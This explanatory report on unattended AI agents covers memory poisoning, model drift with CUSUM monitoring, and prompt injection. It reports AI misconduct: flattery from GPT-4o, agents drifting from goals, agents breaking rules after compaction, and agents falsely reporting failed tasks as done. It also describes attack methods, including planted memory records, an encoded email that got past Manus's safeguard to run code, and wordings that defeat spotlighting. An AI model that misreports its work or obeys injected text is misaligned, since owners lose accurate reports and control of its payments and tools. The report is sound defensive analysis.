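A stronger objection is that the attack succeeds much less often when memory already holds legitimate records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient attack on smaller models. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records in memory, success fell to about 7% and 0%. It rose to 38% and 27% when the software retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker made four attempts instead of two. They conclude that the attack would be very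 hard in a real hospital system with millions of records.

Their test was small, with only one pair of patients, and its software compared the spelling of questions rather than their meaning. But two of the six legitimate records concerned the patient under attack, so they competed directly with the false ones for a place in the input. In Dong and colleagues' main tests, the other users' questions had nothing to do with the victim, yet adding more of them sometimes made the attack less successful. As their number rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and products.

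The number of true records on the same subject therefore probably matters more than the size of the memory. A patient with a long history would have some protection, but a new patient or supplier would have almost none.

According to *MemPoison* (2026), MINJA's false records often come up for unrelated questions and spoil the answers, which might expose the attack. A newer method words its records so that they cluster around a chosen trigger. The software retrieved these records first more than 95% of the time, even as the memory filled with legitimate entries.

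Yang and colleagues tested an attack better suited to unattended agents, because the attacker never talks to the agent. They added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with its ordinary tasks. In the most realistic version, memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, which weakened the attack. The agent pursued the attacker's aim on at most 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. It never did so with Letta, but with Memora, the worst-affected system, it did so at least once in 45% of runs, which averaged about 22 tasks. A single success is enough to cause harm if the task is a payment.

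### Why the harmful session does not show the cause

With poisoned memory, the hidden instruction and the harmful action are in different logs, whereas the same log contains both when an agent follows the instruction at once. Suppose the building firm's agent reads a forged email on 3 March that gives a new account number for the timber merchant, and saves the number in its notes. The merchant's next invoice arrives on 20 April, and the agent pays £1,840 to the fraudster. On 20 May the merchant calls to ask for the money.

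The detection time is 30 days, counted from the payment, but the forged email arrived 78 days before the call. If the firm keeps logs for 60 days, they go back only to 21 March and no longer include the email. The remaining logs show that the agent received a genuine invoice, consulted its notes and paid the account it found there.

To isolate this effect, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, stored a preference for a risky tool in the agent's memory, then started each test task in a new session with no conversation history. Three commercial models chose the risky tool in at least 97% of trials, and never did so when the memory was clean or held only harmless entries. After the researchers explicitly corrected the agent, the behaviour still came back in every trial because the entry was still in memory. An owner who corrects the agent in conversation may therefore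 wrongly think the problem is solved.

Companies already try to plant entries of this kind. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links carry a hidden prompt. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with that prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember a certain company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains that a stored entry can affect later, unrelated conversations without the user realising that the memory has changed.

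The count covers attempts and does not measure how many assistants stored the instruction. The targeted assistants were also used by people, who might question a recommendation. But in a fictional example retold by Cloud Wars, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's advice, without connecting that advice to a summary button clicked weeks earlier and since forgotten.

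### When the model gets the blame

Someone who notices the harm may still fix the wrong thing. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system from three agents that share one document store. One agent retrieves company policies, another summarises them and the last writes a report for executives. The researchers added a false document, written like a compliance policy, to the 90 genuine ones in the store. It led the agents to include customer or patient numbers they were supposed to leave out. The researchers tried 70 false documents and compared the results with runs on the clean store.

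Of the 70 documents, 65 increased the number of violations. Two safety filters, one of them trained specifically to recognise memory poisoning, flagged none of the documents. The team then followed 14 of the most effective documents over 20 sessions. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a violation had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level, and it stayed near there. However, much of the measured harm depends on how the outputs are interpreted. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found it in 87.7%.

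The researchers next gave three automatic diagnosis methods 64 of the failures, all caused by poisoned memory. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Ahad and colleagues' headline claim, that all 64 failures were attributed to the model, is true of only one method. Across all three, 96 of the 192 verdicts identified the model as the cause and 32 correctly identified memory. The methods' developers had also designed them for a different purpose, to find which agent in a team caused a failure and at which step.

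Ahad and colleagues also argue that no examination of the model could settle the question, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. This limit applies only if investigators don't test the memory, which they could do by running the task again with an empty store and checking whether the violation disappears. The agents' written reasoning would often help too, since in it they cited 59 of the 65 effective false documents as authorities.

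The filters' failure lengthens detection time, because nothing raises an alarm until someone notices a forbidden number in a report. A wrong diagnosis then lengthens response time. Suppose the system produces a report every week and the company spends six weeks retraining the model instead of deleting the document from the store, which would take minutes. Six more faulty reports go out in the meantime, and the next one will probably be faulty too, because the document is still there. Automatically switching to an older version of the model would fail for the same reason.

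There is little evidence yet that this happens outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies Microsoft identified as organisations caught in a cycle of pointless retraining, but those companies planted the entries.

### Recording the source of each entry

Software can label every entry with its source when writing it to memory. Ahad and colleagues marked uploaded documents as external. Whenever an agent later retrieved one, the software removed any instruction about which fields a report must contain. This stopped 107 of 110 attacks. The label has to stay with the stored entry. An earlier defence, FIDES, kept its labels only until the session ended and lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

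Labels can also disappear when the agent rewrites the text. If it summarises an external email and saves the summary, the software may record the summary as the agent's own work. The software could prevent this by labelling everything the agent derives from external text as external, but most of the memory of an agent that works from a mailbox would soon carry that label.

The building firm could still use such entries if it limited what the agent may use them for. An external note could help the agent draft a reply but not supply the account number for a payment. Someone would then have to confirm new bank details by hand, as with a key that can pay only registered accounts. The firm would also need to keep the log of the session that created an entry for as long as the entry exists, so that it could trace a false entry to its source.

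### Separate memories and expiry dates

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. But the agent can then no longer learn from other users' tasks, which is the reason for sharing a memory. Separate memories also don't protect the building firm, because its agent has one owner and reads the forged email during its normal work.

The firm could instead keep a separate memory for each kind of work. When Yang and colleagues mixed office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, an instruction aimed at one kind of task sometimes affected the others, though less often. Separate memories would prevent this, but the agent could no longer use a fact learned in one kind of work when doing another.

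Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the effect faded in four of the five systems, but in Letta it still affected around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, which an expiry date would have stopped. Expiry dates don't prevent harm done before the entry expires, however. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim's question. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, the damage reached its full level within five sessions, so an agent that runs every night would be fully affected in less than a week.

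A short expiry period also deletes useful facts, such as the account number of a supplier who sends one invoice a year. If the agent copies a false fact into a new note, the copy gets a new date unless the software keeps the original source's date.

### Checks at writing and at retrieval

Checking entries before they are saved is meant to keep false ones out of memory. The results so far are poor, because a false record can look like an ordinary one. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions, using either a prompt written for this attack or a general one about risk. Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a published defence for agent memory, on their policy documents.

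| Check | Attacks caught | Legitimate items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt, patient records (Dong and colleagues) | 131 of 135 | Not reported |
| Specific prompt, shopping (Dong and colleagues) | 0 of 135 | Not reported |
| General prompt, patient records (Dong and colleagues) | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| General prompt, shopping (Dong and colleagues) | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| A-MemGuard, policy documents (Ahad and colleagues) | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 |

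Sunil and colleagues instead had a language model assign a trust score to each candidate entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted entry had a perfect score, so checking the same score again at retrieval would have removed none of them. The score measured the model's confidence, which was high even for false entries if they were well phrased. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing such claims with a database that the agent cannot change. For the building firm, that means taking account numbers from a supplier register rather than from the agent's notes. This works only for facts that have an authoritative record, and someone has to maintain that record.

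Checks at retrieval can use information that was not available when the record was written. Ahad and colleagues found that their false documents were retrieved for all three agents' queries, while genuine ones were retrieved for only one type of query. A monitor for this pattern separated the two groups perfectly. Separating them would be harder in a larger store, because some genuine rules apply to every task and an attacker could divide the poison among several narrower documents.

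In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a defence around the running agent, where it can restrict what the model reads and does. A language model rewrites the defence after each failure. The defence cut the success rate of memory poisoning to 6.7% and raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack from 56% to 86%. Without an attack, the agent still completed 92% to 95% of its tasks. However, the researchers tested adaptive attackers only on direct prompt injection, so the 6.7% may not hold against someone who keeps rewording a poisoned note.

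### Removing the poison or restoring an earlier copy

If a company suspects that its agent's memory has been poisoned, it can look for the poisoned entry by removing entries one at a time and repeating the task. Ahad and colleagues' version of this test found the right document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. These results came from their sixth attempt, after they had adjusted the procedure and replaced one of the documents, so a fresh trial might go less well. The test doesn't require judging whether a text looks malicious, and software could run it without a person. However, it uses computing time, since testing 90 documents three times each could take 270 repetitions.

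Deleting the false entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it often saves a record of what it did, and that record can contain the poison too. Yang and colleagues observed such copies in all five memory systems. When they used instructions refined for each system, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy. Copies could also make a search that removes one entry at a time miss the cause, since the harm would continue whichever entry was removed.

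Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack removes the false entry and any later entries based on it. The company must know when the false entry arrived, which again depends on a record of its source. Restoring the copy also deletes everything the agent has learned since. If the building firm's agent saves ten notes a day, going back 78 days to 3 March would delete 780 notes. If the firm still has the emails from that period, the agent could process them again, without the forged one, to recover some of the notes.

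In unattended operation, software would have to decide when to restore an earlier copy of the memory, and each false alarm would discard good notes. Quarantine is less drastic because the software only sets aside suspicious entries and anything derived from them, and the agent works without them until someone can review them. If the alarm was false, the firm can put the notes back. Until then, the agent may have to leave some suppliers unpaid because it no longer has their details.

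## Model drift: weeks of degraded answers at Anthropic in 2025

An agent can also get worse without anyone planting false data. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending a small share of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Some users complained about poor answers that month, but the company did not deploy a fix until 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. By then it had found two more faults, and no attacker had caused any of the three.

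### What can change

An agent's error rate depends on the tasks it receives, what counts as a right answer, and the system that produces its answers. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

The *inputs* change when the agent receives tasks unlike its earlier ones. The building firm might start buying from a German supplier whose invoices the model reads less reliably. The model is as good as before, but more of its work is difficult.

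The *right answers* change when the same input calls for a different response, which statisticians call concept drift. Suppose the timber merchant used to charge £40 for delivery on top of the invoice and now includes it in the price. An agent that still adds £40 will overpay every time, even though the invoices look the same and the model hasn't changed.

The *model or serving system* changes when a developer updates the model or when someone alters something around it, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists safety filters, standing instructions, search settings and the routing rules that decide which server handles a request. After any of these changes, a customer may see different behaviour under the same model name.

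The remedy depends on which of the three has changed. An older version of the model would go on adding £40 for delivery.

### The three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on several types of chip and also sells it through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate bugs caused the poor answers.

The fault of 5 August was a routing error that sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server,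 so an agent on a long job could have received one degraded answer after another.

On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The last bug affected how the software chooses each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks at random from the most probable ones. New code, which Anthropic dates to both 25 and 26 August, exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding those tokens. The shortcut sometimes left out the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

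| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 |

The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform, which adds 12 days of response time.

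All three faults were in the serving system. The inputs, the right answers and the model itself had not changed, so requesting an exact version of Sonnet 4 gave customers no protection. Customers who used another host had considerable protection. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the output corruption affected neither platform.

For an unattended agent, the bug that dropped tokens is probably the most dangerous of the three. A basic format check would reject a payment request containing Thai characters. But if the most probable digit in an amount were dropped and the model chose another, £1,840 could become £1,340, and the request would still look valid. Anthropic describes degraded answers but no resulting damage, so this case gives no figure for time to harm.

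### Why the company's tests missed the faults

At first, Anthropic could not distinguish complaints in early August from the usual variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August as the reports became more frequent. Reports rose sharply on 29 August, but its engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. On 9 September, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a notice from Anthropic's status page that described the Sonnet 4 fault as already fixed. A customer who relied on that notice would have learned of the fault too late to act.

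Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests before each release, had engineers try the system by hand, and deployed changes to a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Test results also varied too much between runs to reveal a small drop. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

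Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the servers that handle real requests. For routing errors, running the tests on those servers matters more than making them more sensitive, because a test on a correctly configured server would never detect the error.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI noticed a degraded model much sooner, after about three days. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version,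 which took about 24 hours.

The decline in ChatGPT's answers was easy to notice because it reached every user and flattery is obvious to the person who receives it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports before OpenAI withdrew the update. Anthropic's routing error was harder to notice because it affected fewer than one request in a hundred at first and had no similarly obvious symptom.

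OpenAI's tests had failed too. The automatic tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI suspects that one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A drift monitor that relied on the same ratings might have recorded the decline as an improvement.

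Both companies learned of their problems in large part from complaints by people who read the answers. An agent that pays suppliers overnight has no such readers, so its owner would probably hear of a problem from a supplier or the bank.

### The same pattern in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another period of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the company's programming agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. An update on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. Engineers fixed the bug on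 10 April. On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which harmed the quality of the code, and they removed it four days later.

Once again the changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the decline looked random. Internal tests did not reproduce it at first. The 26 March bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) puts the period at six weeks, while LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that seven weeks passed before the company explained itself.

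This time the faults were in the product around the models, so customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Companies that build agents make the same kinds of changes to reasoning settings, memory and instructions, so they can cause this drift themselves.

### Agents that change during a long run

Some agents change their behaviour within a single run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while the agents received messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. All the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the experiments. A company that upgrades the model but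 keeps the old agent's history may therefore keep some of the old agent's mistakes.

Performance does not always decline gradually over long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a gradual decline, with a median onset after 73 interactions, but this result comes from a simulation, not measurements of real agents.

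A better-documented cause is *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. Seven models never broke the rule while the full history was in their input. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials, and two of them broke it in 59%. In a separate check, agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it.

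Chen deliberately made the summaries short, and violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit tightened from 300 words to 15. Rules in the system message, which the software did not summarise, were unaffected. Reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. The building firm's agent might therefore lose a payment limit stated in an old email, but a limit set in the payment software would remain.

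Experience can also mislead an agent when the right answers change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's participant field, for example, was named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Agents completed a task in one version and then a similar task in the other, without being told of the change. When an agent used the old field name, the calendar accepted the request, stored an event without participants and returned its usual confirmation.

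When the documentation left out the meaning of a value, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. The services were small and artificial, but the meaning of a value can also vary in real ones. For example, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to Todoist, a task-list service, and the lowest in others.

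Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Telling them to read back the stored result and correct it raised success to 69% with incomplete documentation and 91% with complete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The building firm's agent can fix a calendar entry after reading it back, but it may be too late to correct a completed payment.

### Model updates and version pinning

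An update can raise a model's average score and still break tasks that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls such cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks for a signal that predicts them across six updates and six benchmarks, and finds none that works everywhere. For example, the model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions but not on code.

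*Version pinning* means requesting an exact version of a model instead of an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall checked offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list of the versions their aliases currently pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months.

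Pinning lets the owner decide when to switch versions and test the new one on the agent's own tasks first. But it protects only against announced changes. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind a name was the one described in its safety evaluation, and in the Anthropic case, answers changed while the name and the model stayed the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from outside for unannounced changes. Every hour for over four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them, so the true number is uncertain.

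### The CUSUM test

A drift monitor has to distinguish a real rise in errors from bad luck. A standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The owner chooses the normal error rate, p₀, and a higher rate worth detecting, p₁. For each checked task, software calculates a *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the result than the normal one:

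ℓ = ln(p₁ / p₀) for an error, and ℓ = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) for a correct result.

The software adds these values up, resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

With a normal error rate of 2% and a higher rate of 3%, each error adds 0.405 to the sum and each correct result subtracts 0.010. On average, 100 tasks lower the sum by about 0.19 at the normal rate and raise it by about 0.22 at the higher rate. Without the reset, months of good results would build up a large negative sum, and a later rise in errors would take months to cancel it.

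The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ checked tasks. If the owner accepts one false alarm in 100,000 tasks, h is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The delay is then roughly

h / D, where D = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by treating D as the average evidence each task supplies and h as the evidence needed to trigger the alarm. CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest any test can achieve at the same false-alarm rate, by a standard Gary Lorden introduced in 1971 (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

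The table applies the formula to an agent that handles 100 tasks a day, all of them checked, with a normal error rate of 2%.

| New error rate | Checked tasks until the alarm | Days | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 5,200 | 52 | 52 |
| 5% | about 710 | 7 | 21 |
| 10% | about 140 | 1.4 | 11 |

The smallest rise does the most damage because it goes undetected for so long. Lowering the threshold to h = ln(1,000) would help only a little. It would cut the delay in detecting a rise to 3% from 52 days to 31, but it would also cut the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 1,000 days to 10. Checking more tasks works much better. A system that checked all of its 50,000 daily tasks would detect the same rise in under three hours.

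Each row assumes a test designed for the error rate in that row. A test designed for 3% would still detect a rise to 10% after about 370 tasks, but one designed for 10% would be nearly useless against a rise to 3%, because its sum would keep falling on average.

The formula also helps explain why Anthropic's routing error was so hard to see. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 2%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall error rate would rise only from 2% to 2.14%, and CUSUM would need about 220,000 checked tasks to detect the change. If 16% were misrouted, the error rate would be 4.9% and CUSUM would need about 760. If the company had tracked each group of servers separately, about 40 checked tasks from the faulty group would have been enough.

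The owner also has to know the normal error rate. If 1,000 tasks contain 20 errors, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be 2.8%. A test that assumed 2% would then raise repeated false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) similarly criticizes classic CUSUM methods for needing a known or simple starting distribution, which free text does not have.

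### What software can check when nobody labels the results

CUSUM requires a judgement of whether each task went wrong, and in unattended operation there may be nobody to make it. The building firm will learn about some errors later, for example when an underpaid supplier sends a reminder, but a supplier who was overpaid may keep quiet.

Fixed test questions avoid this problem because their answers are known in advance. If the owner pays for the computing time, software could put 5,200 of them to the model in about an hour, whereas collecting that many real tasks would take 52 days. The questions reveal changes in the model, as well as serving faults if they reach the faulty servers. Because the test stays the same, it cannot detect changes in the inputs or correct answers of real tasks.

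The single-letter check by Chauvin and colleagues is much cheaper, at about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices. It shows that something has changed but not whether the answers are worse. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a variant that needs only the output text. Neither method would likely catch a fault like Anthropic's in its early weeks, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, a day of hourly checks would have only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server.

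A company can also compare what two versions of its agent decide to do with the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from asking a person to acting alone. This would reveal that an agent had started acting alone more often, but not that it had paid £1,340 instead of £1,840, since both outcomes are payments.

A monitor could also look for signs of extra effort. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the average number of tool rounds per task rose from 10.7 to 12.7 when the environment changed, then fell to 11.2 by the fourth affected task. A monitor would have to detect this rise quickly. A silent change might not cause one, because the agents in *Experience Rot* mostly repeated their old request and stopped.

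Signals from the text itself have so far been poor at detecting drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a CUSUM rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler rule using another signal detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms on 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted.

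Many companies have another language model grade the answers. If the grader runs on the same servers, it may have the same fault. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many model grades with a few human grades, which raised an alarm sooner when the prompts became harder. Someone still has to grade a small sample but can do it the next day, so the agent does not have to wait for approval.

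### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm indicates that errors have probably increased, but not why.

*Rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the model, helps if a new version caused the decline. It doesn't help if the cause is a merchant's new delivery terms or a false memory record that looks like drift. It may not fix a serving fault if the older version runs on the same servers, in which case moving to another host would be better. Providers also retire old versions. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

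Reducing an agent's permissions limits the damage whatever the cause. The building firm could let its agent keep reading invoices and preparing payments but revoke the key that sends them. Suppliers would have to wait, which is usually cheaper than paying the wrong amount. Stopping the agent completely is safer, but then no work gets done. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new version, until the agent passes its tests again. For a user of the DeepSeek alias, that would have meant a suspension about every two months. The rule also cannot respond to a change that nobody announces or detects.

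These measures work best together. Software could first withdraw the payment key, then run the fixed test questions. If the score has fallen, the likely cause is the model or the serving system, and the software can switch to the previous version or another host and repeat the test. If the score is unchanged, the inputs or the right answers have probably changed, and the agent should stay restricted until someone can investigate. At 100 checked tasks a day and h = ln(100,000), false alarms would interrupt payments less than once every two and a half years on average.

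### Whether drift belongs among security threats

Drift is arguably a reliability problem rather than a security threat, since it needs no attacker. A security team that had to investigate every decline in quality would have less time to respond to attacks.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system's owner rarely knows the cause. Chauvin and colleagues designed their check to respond to any change, including a planted backdoor. They point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A monitor would probably have raised the same alarm each time, and the first response would have been the same.

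An attacker can also exploit a reliability fault. Chen showed that an attacker can use text in a tool result to instruct the summarising step to leave out a rule. The standard version of this attack caused no violations in one model, but an optimised version raised the rate to 65%. This was a laboratory test, though the attack required no access to the model or to the owner's instructions.

Drift can also weaken safeguards. If an update made the checking model in Claude Code's auto mode let through 30% of overreaching actions instead of 17%, more harmful calls would take effect with no attacker involved. A monitor that tracked only the agent's error rate might not show the change.

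## Prompt injection: the Manus email test and the limits of input filters

Unlike drift, prompt injection usually involves an attacker. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the model, its memory or its servers. In October 2026, Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, reported that a single email could make an agent called Manus run a stranger's code. Manus warned its owner about the email, but only after the code had run.

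### One channel for instructions and data

An ordinary database can keep commands and data apart. When the building firm's order system looks up a supplier, a well-written program sends the command and the supplier's name separately. The database then treats the name only as data, even if it looks like a command, such as "Delete All Orders".

A language model has only one channel. The software joins the owner's instructions, the agent's notes and the text of an email into a single sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and the model calculates

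P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ).

Every token in the model's input can affect the output, whoever wrote it. Developers mark where the owner's instructions end and the email begins, and train models to give the owner's instructions more weight. But the model learns this preference only from examples, so unusual wording may overcome it.

Emails also contain requests that the agent should act on. The timber merchant may write "please quote order 2217 on the payment" or "please use our new account from now on". Both are polite requests about a payment, but only the second could send money to a thief. An agent that ignored every request in its mailbox would not be very useful, so the model has to judge each one from its wording and context.

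Two common defences are meant to make the boundary clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, such as an email, and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work while reading text that an attacker has tampered with.

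With the benchmark's standard attack text, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the attacker in 28% of cases under spotlighting and 21% under sandwiching. When the researchers searched for wordings that suited each defence, the figures rose to 99% and 95%. Without any defence, the agent obeyed the standard text in 30% of cases and the wordings found by search in 100%. One successful wording presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little against this trick, because the false step seems necessary to fulfil that request.

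### The Manus test

Manus carries out tasks for its users and can connect to their accounts with other services. Salt Labs connected it to a Gmail mailbox, so anyone who knew the address could send it text. Manus could also run code on a server.

According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain form. Manus replied that the instruction was malicious. However, Salt Labs noticed that the agent had already been trying to follow the email when a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it, so the protection depended on recognising the danger in time.

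The researchers tried several ways of disguising program code until a rare encoding got past the safeguard. They used it to encode a harmless test statement, which they put in an email. Manus read the email and tried to decode the strange text, apparently in order to display it. Decoding it ran the code on the server, and the researchers saw the output they expected. Manus notified the owner only after the code had run.

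On the time condition, the harm came before detection, so no response could have been fast enough. Even if the warning followed within a second, a real attacker's code could already have copied a key, sent out a file or begun a longer attack. Salt Labs ran only a harmless statement, which proves that an outsider could run code but not how much that code could have reached.

The software could have stopped the attack without a person, and without recognising the disguise, by refusing to pass anything from an email to a tool that runs code. Running the code in an environment without credentials or an internet connection would have limited the damage. Salt Labs similarly concludes that checks on prompts and model behaviour are necessary, but that security must also cover what the agent does. Salt Security has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though the order of events supports it.

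The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. Other agents have similar access. According to a Menlo report cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

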